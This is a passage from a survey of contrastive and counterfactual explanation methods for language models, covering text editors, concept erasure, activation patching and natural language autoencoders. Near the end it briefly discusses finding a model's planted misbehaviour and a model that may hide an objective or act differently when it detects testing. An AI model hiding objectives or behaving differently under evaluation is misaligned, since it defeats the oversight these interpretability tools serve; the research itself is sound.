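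Polyjuice generates the same sentences for every classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that these sentences can explain a particular model only after someone runs that model on them and keeps the ones that change its prediction most. The survey questions whether this selection is enough.

The disadvantage of editing without the classifier depends on the text. Dobiczek and colleagues tested editors on the central bank statements, which a classifier sorts into those that favour tighter policy, looser policy or neither, and gave each editor five attempts per sentence. Polyjuice reached the foil for 34% of the sentences. RELITC, which hides important words and refills them much as MiCE does, reached it for 74% and made edits less than half as large. But central bank employees found RELITC's sentences slightly less plausible than Polyjuice's, because it used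 financial terms wrongly. The employees rated only five examples per editor, and every editor averaged below 2.5 out of 5 for plausibility.

Other comparisons found a similar trade-off. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) tested five methods on BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. Methods that use the classifier's internal values to replace words were good at changing the label, while those based on large language models wrote more natural text. *CEval* (2024), a benchmark for methods that edit text, also found that no method was best at everything.

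Dobiczek and colleagues also tried GPT-4o, a much stronger language model, as an editor. They gave it the sentence to change and a few example sentences for each label. It had the highest success rate and its sentences seemed plausible, but the researchers argue that such an editor adds nothing to our knowledge of the classifier. I think this goes too far, because the classifier's response to a new sentence is a fact about the classifier regardless of how the sentence was produced. But it may be a rather uninteresting fact. If an editor turns a dentist's biography into an unmistakable surgeon's biography, any competent classifier will change its label, so the change shows only that this classifier is competent.

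### Editing with large language models

Researchers now mostly prompt a large language model for the edit, so they don't need to train an editor. A single attempt often fails, so Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, put the language model in a loop called iFlip. The language model receives the text, the current label and the foil, and writes an edited version. The classifier, a separate model, then labels this version. If the label is the foil, iFlip stops and returns the edit. Otherwise, the language model receives its failed attempt with feedback and tries again, up to five times.

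iFlip can use three kinds of feedback, alone or together. One is the probability that the classifier gives to its predicted label. Another is a list of the words that matter most to the classifier according to an attribution method, such as SHAP. The third is a written critique, in which the language model comments on its own attempt and suggests improvements.

Wang and colleagues tested iFlip with three open language models on film reviews, news articles with four topics, and SNLI, where a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The classifiers were versions of BERT. With the largest language model, LLaMA3.3-70B, and all three kinds of feedback, iFlip changed the label of every film review and of 97.5% of the news articles, compared with 92.4% and 63.6% for the best of three earlier methods. On SNLI, iFlip changed only about 60% of the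 labels, whether it edited the first sentence or the second. Over all the experiments, its flip rate was 78.8% higher in relative terms than that of the earlier methods, and its edits were about 5% less similar to the original.

Two of the three earlier methods make only one attempt, so some of this advantage comes from trying more often. The paper's tests show how much. The table gives flip rates for the smallest language model, OLMo2-7B, with different kinds of feedback. "None" means the model tries again without new information, and "random words" means it gets a made-up list of important words.

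| Feedback | Film reviews | News | SNLI, first sentence | SNLI, second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Random words | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| Important words (SHAP) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| Probability | 96.4% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 82.6% |
| Written critique | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Without any feedback, iFlip changed 74.2% of the news labels, compared with 51% for the best earlier method using the same language model. Real feedback raised this by at most six percentage points, and random words did almost as well. On the first sentences of SNLI, random words did better than any of the real feedback in the table. Accurate information about the classifier therefore seems to contribute less than repeated attempts do, but pointing to the most important words rather than the least important ones did reduce the amount of editing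 by 11%.

Stopping at the first success matters more. When the loop continued after a flip, the language model often undid it. With probability feedback, continuing lowered the flip rate on film reviews from 96.4% to 67.7%.

These flip rates are not directly comparable with MiCE's, because Ross and colleagues count only edits that produce the foil, while Wang and colleagues count any change of label. Under the second rule, an edit meant to turn "sports" into "business" counts as a success even if the classifier outputs "world". The two rules are equivalent for film reviews, which have only two labels.

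Three people rated edits of ten news articles on a six-point scale. They gave iFlip 5.1 for how completely the edits explained the decision, compared with 3.3 for the better of two earlier methods. This is weak evidence because there were so few people and articles, and it concerns the explanations' plausibility rather than their faithfulness.

Prompting works less well in other languages and on harder tasks. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models edit texts in six languages in a single attempt. Between 73% and 92% of the edits changed the label when the task was recognising a topic, but only 34% to 51% did when it was deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The most common fault was copying text without making a real change.

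Writing the edit in English and then translating it usually raised the flip rate. With one model, the rate for German topics rose from 77% to 94%. But the translated edits were on average 15% less similar to the original, because translation also changes wording unrelated to the edit. If the label changes, it is hard to know whether the edit or the translation caused the change.

### The correct label and the predicted label

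An edit can change the classifier's prediction, the correct label, or both. Changing "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery" to "Cardiac Surgery" in a biography changes the correct label, so a classifier is right to switch to "surgeon". Changing 7/10 to 4/10 at the end of a glowing review leaves the review positive, or at least mostly positive, so the classifier's switch to "negative" reveals a fault. An edit that changes the correct label but not the prediction also reveals a fault, but a method that searches for changed predictions will discard it.

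An edit used as an explanation only has to change the prediction, but an edit used as training data needs a correct label. Ross and colleagues therefore warn against simply training on MiCE's edits. Adding the review with the 4/10 rating to the training data as a negative example would strengthen the shortcut that the edit revealed.

Running the classifier shows whether an edit changed the prediction, but not whether it changed the correct label, since the classifier may be wrong. To check the label, researchers often use another model as the judge. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied which model to choose in *Truth or Twist?* and concluded that a fully automatic process may be inadequate for producing training data, and that people still need to be involved.

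Some researchers look for edits that change the output but not the correct answer. *CoCoGEC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that correct grammar. In one of its examples, GPT-4 corrects "least" to "most" in a sentence about discovery learning, but misses the same mistake in a longer passage about active participation. The method rewrites the words around a mistake, or adds sentences before and after it, without changing the mistake itself. If the system's correction then changes, it depends on context that should be irrelevant. Training on the edited texts improved accuracy on three sets of longer texts by 10, 11 and 21 points out of 100.

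### What a flip establishes

Running the classifier on the original and edited texts shows that it outputs the fact for the first and the foil for the second. Anyone with access to the classifier can check this claim about its behaviour, which doesn't rely on the assumptions behind attribution, such as that words contribute independently.

The editor's changes together caused the flip, but they may not all have been necessary. Suppose the logit difference is 2 for the original text and −1 after an editor has replaced two words. Replacing only the first word might give −0.8, and replacing only the second might give 1.8. The first replacement is then enough to produce the foil and the second contributes almost nothing, but the edit doesn't show this difference. Flipping sets exclude unnecessary changes by definition, but MiCE doesn't guarantee that its edits do, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge.

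A flip also doesn't show how the classifier reached either label. Wang and colleagues ran a different classifier, RoBERTa, on the edits that iFlip had found for BERT. With LLaMA3.3-70B as the editor, about 94% of the edited film reviews changed RoBERTa's label too. The two classifiers may work quite differently inside, yet the same edits would serve as the explanation for both. Edits that transfer this well probably change the sentiment of the review itself, and we learn little from them about what is specific to BERT.

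Many different edits can usually change the same prediction, and the explanation depends on which one the editor finds. Ross and colleagues compared MiCE with people on 76 film reviews for which the human edit also changed the classifier's label. The edits were similar in size, with a minimality of 0.149 for people and 0.179 for MiCE. But MiCE changed only 30% of the words that people had changed. Changing the same number of words at random would have matched up to 18%, so the agreement was not far above chance. Both sets of edits changed the label, but they would have given a reader different ideas of which words mattered.

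*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) applies this method to models that write text. These models have no label to flip, so the paper scores the outputs that a prompt leads to. A prompt about "the Tinker Bell school of foreign policy" had a score of 6 out of 100 with one model. Editing any one of five words brings the score down to 0, so the paper lists each as a separate explanation: "is", "the", "Bell", "of" and "foreign". A user would probably find "foreign" convincing on its own and be baffled by "of", though the evidence for both is the same.

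An editor that has to write fluently is unlikely to try a misspelling or a stray symbol, even if that would be enough to flip the label, and will produce a larger, more sensible edit instead. Ross and colleagues require fluency because classifiers can behave oddly on text unlike their training data, and a user who wants to know how a classifier handles ordinary reviews may not care about stray symbols. But fluent edits can make a classifier look more reasonable than it is. Someone checking whether it is easy to fool needs the smallest change that flips the label, even if the resulting text isn't fluent.

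It is difficult to measure how far an editor falls short of the best edit, because nobody knows that edit in advance. In *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023) got around this by feeding an edited text back to the editor and asking for the original label. Undoing the first edit is a known solution, so if the editor makes a larger change than that, it must have missed a smaller one.

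One way to make an individual explanation more reliable is to undo its changes one at a time, rerunning the classifier each time to find the unnecessary ones. A 230-word film review in which MiCE has changed 17% of the words contains about 40 changes, so this takes about 40 runs, whereas testing every combination would take about a trillion. Undoing changes one at a time can miss pairs that are unnecessary together but not separately. Another way is to show users several different edits, preferably from different editors, so they can see that no single edit is *the* reason for the prediction.

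One edit that changes a prediction does not establish a general rule. If an edit suggests that a classifier relies on ratings, the direct test is to change only the rating in many reviews and count how often the label changes.

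## Changing the model's hidden representation

Editing the text can show that a prediction depends on certain words, but not which information in those words the model used. Suppose a classifier stops labelling Ms. Azevedo a paralegal when an editor changes "Ms." to "Mr." It may be using her gender, or it may only have learned that "Ms." often appears near "paralegal". To test whether the prediction depends on gender, researchers can leave the text alone and remove or alter the information about gender in the hidden representation. They then run the remaining layers as usual and compare the outputs. But the altered representation is a list of numbers, so nobody can check by reading it that only the information about gender changed.

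### Erasing a concept

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method of concept erasure called iterative null-space projection. To erase gender from representations of biographies, it works as follows:

1. Collect the hidden representations of many biographies, each with a label for the person's gender.
2. Train a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the gender from the representation **h**. The probe has a row of weights **w** and bases its prediction on **w** · **h**.
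3. Remove the part of every representation that lies along **w**: **h**′ = **h** − [(**w** · **h**) / (**w** · **w**)] **w**. Now **w** · **h**′ = 0 for every biography, so this probe can no longer tell them apart.
4. Train a new probe on the changed representations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the more common gender.

The third step is the opposite of the contrastive projection, which keeps only the part along one direction.

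The earlier example with **h** = (2, 1, 3) shows how erasure changes a contrast. Suppose the first gender probe has weights (0, 0, 1) and the second (1, 1, 0). Removing the first direction leaves (2, 1, 0), and then removing the second leaves (0.5, −0.5, 0). The logit difference between "dentist" and "surgeon" falls from 1 to −0.5, so the model now outputs "surgeon". The difference between "dentist" and "accountant" falls from 5 to 0.5. Each fall equals **u** · **r**, where **u** is the contrastive direction and **r** = (1.5, 1.5, 3) is the total removed from **h**. Erasing a concept from the last layer therefore affects a contrast only if the erased part has a nonzero component along **u**.

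Ravfogel and colleagues first tested the method on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. A linear probe distinguished words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy before erasure and 49.3% accuracy after 35 rounds. Hand-picked directions worked much less well. Removing ten of them, such as "woman" minus "man", left the accuracy at 80.7%, while removing ten learned directions lowered it to 54.4%. Gender is evidently spread over many directions, most of which people would not think to pick.

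They then used 300 probes to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies. In this experiment, they trained each probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen occupation, because erasing gender over a whole dataset can still leave it detectable within one occupation, such as nursing. The accuracy of an occupation classifier fell from 80.9% to 75.2%, and the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their occupations fell from 0.184 to 0.095.

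### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a representation contains information, but not that the model uses it, because the probe is a separate classifier and may rely on something the model's later layers ignore. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses a property by erasing it and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They erased six grammatical properties, one at a time, from BERT's last hidden layer and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

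Removing anything from a representation might lower accuracy, so the test needs controls. Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this lowers accuracy just as much, there is no evidence that BERT used the property. In a second control, they gave BERT the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, losing the property is enough to explain the drop.

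BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any change. Its accuracy was so high because it could see the words it had to predict. The last three columns of the table give its accuracy after each change.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Random directions removed | Property erased | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role in the sentence | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
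| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses the information erased from its hidden representation comes from the 12 parts of speech. Erasing them harmed BERT's predictions a great deal, while removing 264 random directions did little harm. Giving the part-of-speech labels back repaired the damage. In individual sentences, Elazar and colleagues found that BERT had replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" after the erasure.

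A hidden representation can contain information that the model doesn't use for its predictions. For example, probes could easily identify the starts and ends of phrases from BERT's representations, but BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was erased. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing a property harmed BERT's predictions, although six is a small number for such a comparison.

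The result for grammatical roles is much weaker than it looks. BERT's representation has 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all of it, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy to 12.3%. In a second experiment, the researchers hid the words BERT had to predict, as in its original training. Erasing grammatical roles and removing random directions then both lowered accuracy to 4.7%. By the researchers' rule, this gives no evidence that BERT used the roles. The random control was needed to show this, because erasing the roles lowered accuracy more than erasing any other property did.

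### What a linear erasure can miss

The method removes only the information that a linear probe can find. After erasure, linear probes could only guess gender, but a small neural network that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on the same word embeddings recovered it with 85% accuracy.

This limitation matters less for a contrast at the last layer. Whether the model prefers "paralegal" to "attorney" depends on whether **u** · **h** is above some threshold, which is a linear test. If no linear test can detect gender in the erased representations, this one can't either, at least over the dataset as a whole.

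The objection is stronger for earlier layers, because the layers after them are not linear and can recover the information. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, linear probes could still detect it later in the network, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than normal. If erasing a concept from an early layer leaves the output unchanged, the model may have recovered the concept. A changed output is better evidence that the model uses the concept, provided that erasing random directions doesn't have the same effect. *Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear probes with neural networks and uses their gradients to decide what to remove, which also erases some of the information that linear probes miss.

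Erasing a property only from the last layer misses any use the model made of it earlier. Erasing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer made no difference, but erasing them from the middle layers lowered its accuracy at predicting masked words. Repeating the test at every layer solves this problem, and can also correct a mistaken impression from probes about where the model uses a property. When BERT was predicting masked words, probes could read parts of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but erasing them did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12.

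### Moving a representation to the other value

Erasure tests how a model behaves without a concept, but a contrastive question often concerns the concept's opposite value. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced AlterRep, a method for changing a concept to its opposite value. In one example, "The skater the officers love [blank] happy", the correct word is "is", because the verb agrees with "the skater". If BERT wrongly treated the blank as part of the clause "the officers love", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is". The concept to change is therefore whether the blank is inside the clause.

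AlterRep first finds eight directions for this concept by null-space projection. It keeps the part **h**ₙ of the representation that lies outside those directions and rebuilds the rest. If each **w** has length 1, the version that encodes "inside the clause" is

**h**⁺ = **h**ₙ + α Σ |**w** · **h**| **w**

The sum runs over the eight directions. The absolute value makes every probe classify the blank as inside the clause, whatever the original representation encoded. Putting a minus sign in front of α makes the representation encode "outside" instead. The number α sets the strength of the change. Ravfogel and colleagues used α = 4 and found similar trends with other values.

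The researchers measured the wrong verb's share of the combined probability of "is" and "are", which is 1 minus the fact's share if the correct verb is the fact. It averaged 8% before any change. Encoding the blank as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect at layer 7 of 12. Encoding the blank as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. But there was little room to improve because BERT was nearly always right to begin with. In the sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, encoding the blank as outside lowered the share by up to 16 points.

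Several comparisons make it likely that the concept was responsible. Changing ten sets of random directions did not produce the same pattern. Changing the concept's directions had little effect when both nouns were singular or both were plural, in which case the clause boundary could not affect the choice of verb. The concept's directions also came from past-tense sentences, where most verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so these directions probably didn't encode the noun's number.

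Probes could detect the clause boundary in every layer, but only changes to the representation in the middle layers had the predicted effect. Directions learned from one kind of relative clause also worked on other kinds, though less strongly, so BERT seems to represent the boundary partly in a way that is shared across kinds of relative clause. An explanation of why the model predicted "is" rather than "are" can therefore refer to a grammatical property that no single word in the sentence expresses.

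### Removing a concept without its companions

Probes learn to predict a label from any information that helps, including features that are only correlated with it. In the biographies Ravfogel and colleagues studied, the words whose influence changed most after gender erasure included "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her", but also some that seemed unrelated to gender. If women in the data work in schools more often than men, erasing gender may also remove some information about schools. A change in the output caused by losing that information would then look like an effect of gender.

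Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020), in *CausaLM*, try to prevent this by retraining the encoder, the part of the model that produces the representation. They continue BERT's usual training with two additional classifiers. One predicts the concept to forget, such as gender, and the other predicts a concept to keep, such as race. The training minimises

L = L(usual tasks) + L(race) − λ L(gender)

Each L is an error, and λ sets the weight on forgetting. Because of the minus sign, the encoder learns to make gender hard to predict, while the gender classifier is still trained to predict it. Feder and colleagues then train one task classifier on the original encoder and another on the retrained one. For each text, they add up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for each label, then average these sums over all texts.

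To find out whether this gives the right answer, the researchers needed cases where they knew the true effect. They generated 33,738 sentences about people's moods, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and made a second version of each by changing the person's gender or apparent race. The true effect is the difference between a classifier's outputs on the two versions. The table compares it with the estimates from CausaLM and from null-space projection. "Strong correlation" means the researchers had deliberately linked the concept to certain moods in the data.

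| Concept | True effect | CausaLM | Null-space projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, almost no correlation | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender, strong correlation | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race, almost no correlation | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race, strong correlation | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

CausaLM's estimates were never off by more than 0.04. Null-space projection's estimates were always too high, and for race without a correlation the estimate was 42 times too high. Feder and colleagues suggest that the projection removed information about other concepts along with the intended one. General damage to the representation, the kind measured by the random control, could also have contributed.

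One weakness of CausaLM is that researchers must decide in advance which related concepts to keep, and the method does nothing to preserve those they overlook. It also compares two separately trained classifiers, so some of the difference between them may come from the retraining. The resulting explanation is less directly about the original classifier than one obtained by changing a representation inside it. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) goes further in relying on a separate model. It trains a second model to imitate the first on both original and approximately counterfactual texts, then uses it to explain the first.

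Removing fewer directions may also help. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single well-chosen projection hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of null-space projection and changed the rest of the space less. Null-space projection did better on one test of bias, but the paper concludes that a single projection is better for removing an attribute.

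### Word overlap, negation and gender

Jacovi and colleagues erased a concept from the last layer of RoBERTa-large and measured the change in the fact's share of the combined probability of fact and foil. By this measure, a concept can matter against one foil but not another. In a preliminary check, the method recovered cues that they had planted in the training data.

One of their tasks was sentence inference, where the label is "entailment" if the second sentence follows from the first, and otherwise "contradiction" or "neutral". Classifiers are known to favour entailment when all the content words of the second sentence also appear in the first. Erasing this word overlap changed the share of "entailment" by 0.433 against "neutral", but by only 0.006 against "contradiction".

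This fits the data, where the classifier labelled 64.4% of the pairs with full overlap as entailment, 29.2% as contradiction and only 6.3% as neutral. A sentence that reuses the same words usually says the same thing or denies it, and seldom raises something new. The explanation that the classifier "relies on word overlap to predict entailment" leaves out that overlap helps it rule out neutral but hardly helps it rule out contradiction.

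But the gap between the two figures may be exaggerated, because this measure barely changes when the foil is already very unlikely. Measuring the change in the logit difference would show how much of the gap is real.

Erasure gave inconclusive results for negation, so Jacovi and colleagues rewrote the second sentence in 180 pairs by hand, adding a negation without changing the meaning. For example, "A man is moving on the water" became "A man is not sitting still on the water". The negation favoured "contradiction" over "entailment" by 0.195 and over "neutral" by 0.051. They suspect that the classifier uses negation but that the concept is not detectable in the last layer, in which case erasure there would have missed it.

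Some concepts are useful without favouring the fact over a particular foil. For example, some sentence pairs are easy to classify from the second sentence alone, and Jacovi and colleagues treated this as a concept too. When the classifier predicted entailment, erasing the concept had almost no effect against either foil (−0.005 against "contradiction" and −0.031 against "neutral"). On SNLI, where the second sentence reveals more about the label, the effects were large and roughly equal, at 0.505 and 0.463.

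The other task was to predict one of 27 occupations from a biography. Erasing gender had the largest effect on the choice between "paralegal" and "attorney", where it changed the share of "paralegal" by 0.804. The next largest effect was 0.225, for "professor" against "teacher". In the data, 9% of paralegals and 62% of attorneys are men. The two occupations are similar in other ways, so gender is more useful for telling them apart than for telling a paralegal from, say, a surgeon.

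Jacovi and colleagues also masked names and pronouns in the text. "Attorney" was again the foil most affected when the classifier predicted "paralegal", but the change was only about 0.105. For "nurse" against "physician", the change was 0.035 with masking and 0.084 with erasure.

### Why erasure and masking disagree

Both interventions are meant to remove gender, but for paralegals one has almost eight times the effect of the other. The following explanations are inferences from other results, and the experiments of Jacovi and colleagues don't show which, if any, is correct.

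Masking leaves many clues in place. A biography may mention a women's college or a men's choir, and earlier layers can encode gender from such details before the last layer. Ravfogel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.896 between an occupation classifier's gender gap and the percentage of women in each occupation. Erasing gender from the representation reduced the correlation to 0.425. An earlier study they cite removed names and pronouns instead, and still found a correlation of 0.71. So masking probably understates how much the classifier relies on gender.

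Erasure probably overstates the effect of gender, because it can remove other information too. Gender and occupation are closely linked in these biographies, so directions that predict gender may also encode information about the work of paralegals and attorneys. In Feder and colleagues' tests, null-space projection gave estimates up to 3.6 times the true effect of gender, even when gender had almost no correlation with the labels.

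Erasure also sets the gender component to zero, which need not be halfway between the values for men and women. If both groups have values on the same side of zero, removing the component moves all their representations towards the same label. Predictions would change, but we would learn nothing from this about the difference between men and women.

The measure can magnify the gap between masking and erasure. Suppose a biography has a logit difference of 4 in favour of "paralegal", which gives a share of 0.982. Masking that lowers the difference by 2 would reduce the share to 0.881, a change of 0.10. Erasure that lowers it by 5.5 would reduce the share to 0.182, a change of 0.80. The effect of erasure would then look eight times as large as that of masking, although it is less than three times as large on the logits. The published figures are averages over many biographies, so this calculation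 shows only that such a distortion is possible.

Further experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Erasing gender from the model's representations of biographies whose names and pronouns are already masked would show how much the remaining gender clues contribute. Removing random directions would show how much of the 0.804 comes from general damage to the representation. Until then, the 0.804 is stronger evidence that gender affects this contrast than of the size of its effect.

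### Copying a representation from another prompt

Activation patching copies a hidden representation from one run of the model into another, so the new value is at least one that the model produced. It needs only two prompts that differ in one detail, whereas erasure needs a labelled dataset and a set of probes.

Take the prompts "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and "The capital of the state containing Oakland is". The correct answers are Austin, in Texas, and Sacramento, in California. To explain "why Austin rather than Sacramento?", a researcher would do the following:

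1. Run the model on the Dallas prompt and record the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento".
2. Run it on the Oakland prompt, record the same difference, and save the hidden representations at every word and layer.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but replace the representation at one word and one layer with the saved one from the Oakland run.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and see how far the logit difference has moved towards its value for Oakland.

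Suppose the difference is 4 for Dallas and −3 for Oakland, so the two runs are 7 apart. The table gives invented results for three replacements in a model with 30 layers.

| Representation replaced | Logit difference afterwards | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| City name, layer 1 | −3 | 100% |
| City name, layer 20 | 3.3 | 10% |
| Last word, layer 20 | −1.6 | 80% |

Replacing the hidden representation of the city name in an early layer has much the same effect as editing the text. By layer 20, replacing it hardly matters, but replacing the representation of the last word does. This suggests that the information distinguishing the two answers has moved from the city name to the last word by then.

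*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who tested the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 on the Dallas question. The researchers had found a feature, a direction in the model's internal activity, that seemed to stand for Texas and became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed it and put a feature for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". They changed a feature rather than copying a representation from another prompt, but the logic is the same. If the model had not used its representation of Texas, the answer should not have changed in this way, so the experiment could have counted against the explanation.

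Finding the features took a lot of work because the researchers had to train a second, more readable model to imitate the first and then study each prompt by hand. The features come from the second model, but the answer "Sacramento" came from the original, so the test is somewhat independent of the second model.

Replacing only part of a representation could give more detail, since a single direction might stand for a single concept. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the output can change as if the concept had changed when the replacement has instead activated a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model was not using.

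For example, suppose part of the representation consists of two numbers, *a* and *b*. The number *a* is 1 for Dallas and −1 for Oakland, but later layers don't use it. The number *b* strongly affects the output but is 0 for both prompts. The logit difference is *c* + 5*b*, where *c* comes from elsewhere in the model and is 2 for Dallas and −2 for Oakland.

Replacing both numbers turns (1, 0) into (−1, 0). The logit difference stays at 2, which correctly shows that this part of the representation doesn't matter to the contrast. If the researcher patches only the direction (1, 1), *a* + *b* takes its Oakland value of −1 while *a* − *b* keeps its Dallas value of 1, so *a* = 0 and *b* = −1. The logit difference becomes 2 − 5 = −3, and the model answers "Sacramento". The direction seems to control the answer only because the patch turned a difference in *a*, which doesn't affect the logit difference,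 into a change in *b*, which was the same for both prompts.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations also meet it. They attribute the illusions that Makelov and colleagues observed in practice to how those researchers trained and evaluated their patches. They still credit Makelov and colleagues' examples with advancing the field.

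The two sides disagree more about how common the problem is and what to call it than about whether it can happen. Makelov and colleagues write that patching part of a representation is not inherently unsuitable, and they look for the additional evidence it would need. In the example, patching all of (*a*, *b*) would have exposed the mistake, because if a part contains the real cause, patching more of the representation should not remove the effect. This check can fail, because a larger patch can include other numbers that cancel the effect.

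### From changed representations to readable text

Researchers can report the effect of changing a representation as a number, such as a shift of 3 in a logit difference, but readers may want to see how the change affects the text the model writes. One approach is to generate text with the changed model, which many studies do by taking the most probable word at each step. According to *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024), this does not produce the counterfactual of a particular text, meaning the text the model would have written on that occasion if the change had already been in place.

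Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two texts may differ by chance. The paper treats the model as a set of equations in which the text depends on the prompt, the model and random numbers. Adding a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and choosing the word with the highest total selects each word with exactly its softmax probability. Suppose the logits are 2 for "he" and 1 for "she", and the random numbers are 0.3 and 0.5. The totals are 2.3 and 1.5, so the model writes "he". If an intervention changes the logits to 1.5 and 1.6, the same random numbers give 1.8 and 2.1, and the model writes "she". Because the random numbers are the same in both cases, the intervention must have caused the difference.

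The random numbers behind an existing text are unknown, so the method has to draw ones that would have led to that text. Several sets of numbers could produce the same text, and they can lead to different counterfactuals. The resulting pair of readable texts shows what an intervention does to the model's writing, but doesn't describe the representation.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in 2026, are designed to put the representation directly into words. As Šekrst and Geld explain, they consist of two adapted copies of the language model under study. One copy turns a hidden representation into a short English description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the representation from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction close to the original. A reconstruction score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0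 means no better than always returning the average representation. Autoencoders for three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a high score shows that a description identifies a representation, but not that it correctly explains what the representation does. They imagine describing a representation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part may be enough to reconstruct the representation, in which case deleting the second part would not lower the score. A false account of the representation's purpose could score just as well if it led to a similar reconstruction.

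The developers' tests partly support this. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so the score is somewhat sensitive to truth. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, as one would expect if the score rewards closeness to the topic. All of these claims were about the text the model had read, not its processing. The proportion of invented details stayed flat during training, so better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful.

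The descriptions can still lead to discoveries. An automated investigator used them to find the cause of a model's planted misbehaviour without access to the model's training data. The developers recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests are least available when people most want them, such as when a model may be hiding an objective. For example, experiments confirmed that some internal state differs between test situations and ordinary use, but they did not show whether that state is a belief about being tested, as it was described, or a reaction to artificial-looking prompts.

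Developers can test a description by editing it. In one case, Claude was writing a rhyming couplet, and the description of its representation at the end of the first line mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", reconstructed a representation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's own representation. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This shows that the difference between the two descriptions corresponds to something that affects the choice between "rabbit" and "mouse". The reconstruction score could not have shown this, because it depends only on how close two vectors are. Further experiments would be needed to determine whether the model has a plan, as described, or only a tendency towards a certain word.

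## Tracing the difference between two outputs to input words

Changing a hidden representation can show what information a model uses, but people reading its output usually want to know which words in the prompt led to it. Attribution methods score each input word's contribution. Researchers have mostly applied them to classifiers with a few labels. A model that writes text chooses every token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so explaining why it chose one word means explaining many decisions at once.

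*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which is reasonable because "from" rules out almost every verb that doesn't end in "-ing". But that score doesn't explain why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying" or "walking", which fit just as well after "from". Contrastive scores pick out "dog" when "barking" is compared with "crying", and "stop" when it is compared with "walking".

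Explaining the probability of "barking" instead of its logit would not solve the problem. Such an explanation contrasts "barking" with a mixture of all the other tokens, and someone who sees only the scores can't tell which tokens dominate the mixture.

### Three contrastive scores

Yin and Neubig applied three existing attribution methods to the difference between two outputs. Here, d(**x**) is the logit difference when the model reads the text **x**, and **x**ᵢ is the vector that represents word *i* at the model's input.

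- The contrastive gradient norm is ‖∇ᵢ d‖₁. Here ∇ᵢ d is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to **x**ᵢ, and the norm adds up the absolute values in it.
- Contrastive gradient times input is ∇ᵢ d · **x**ᵢ. It multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching number in **x**ᵢ and adds up the products.
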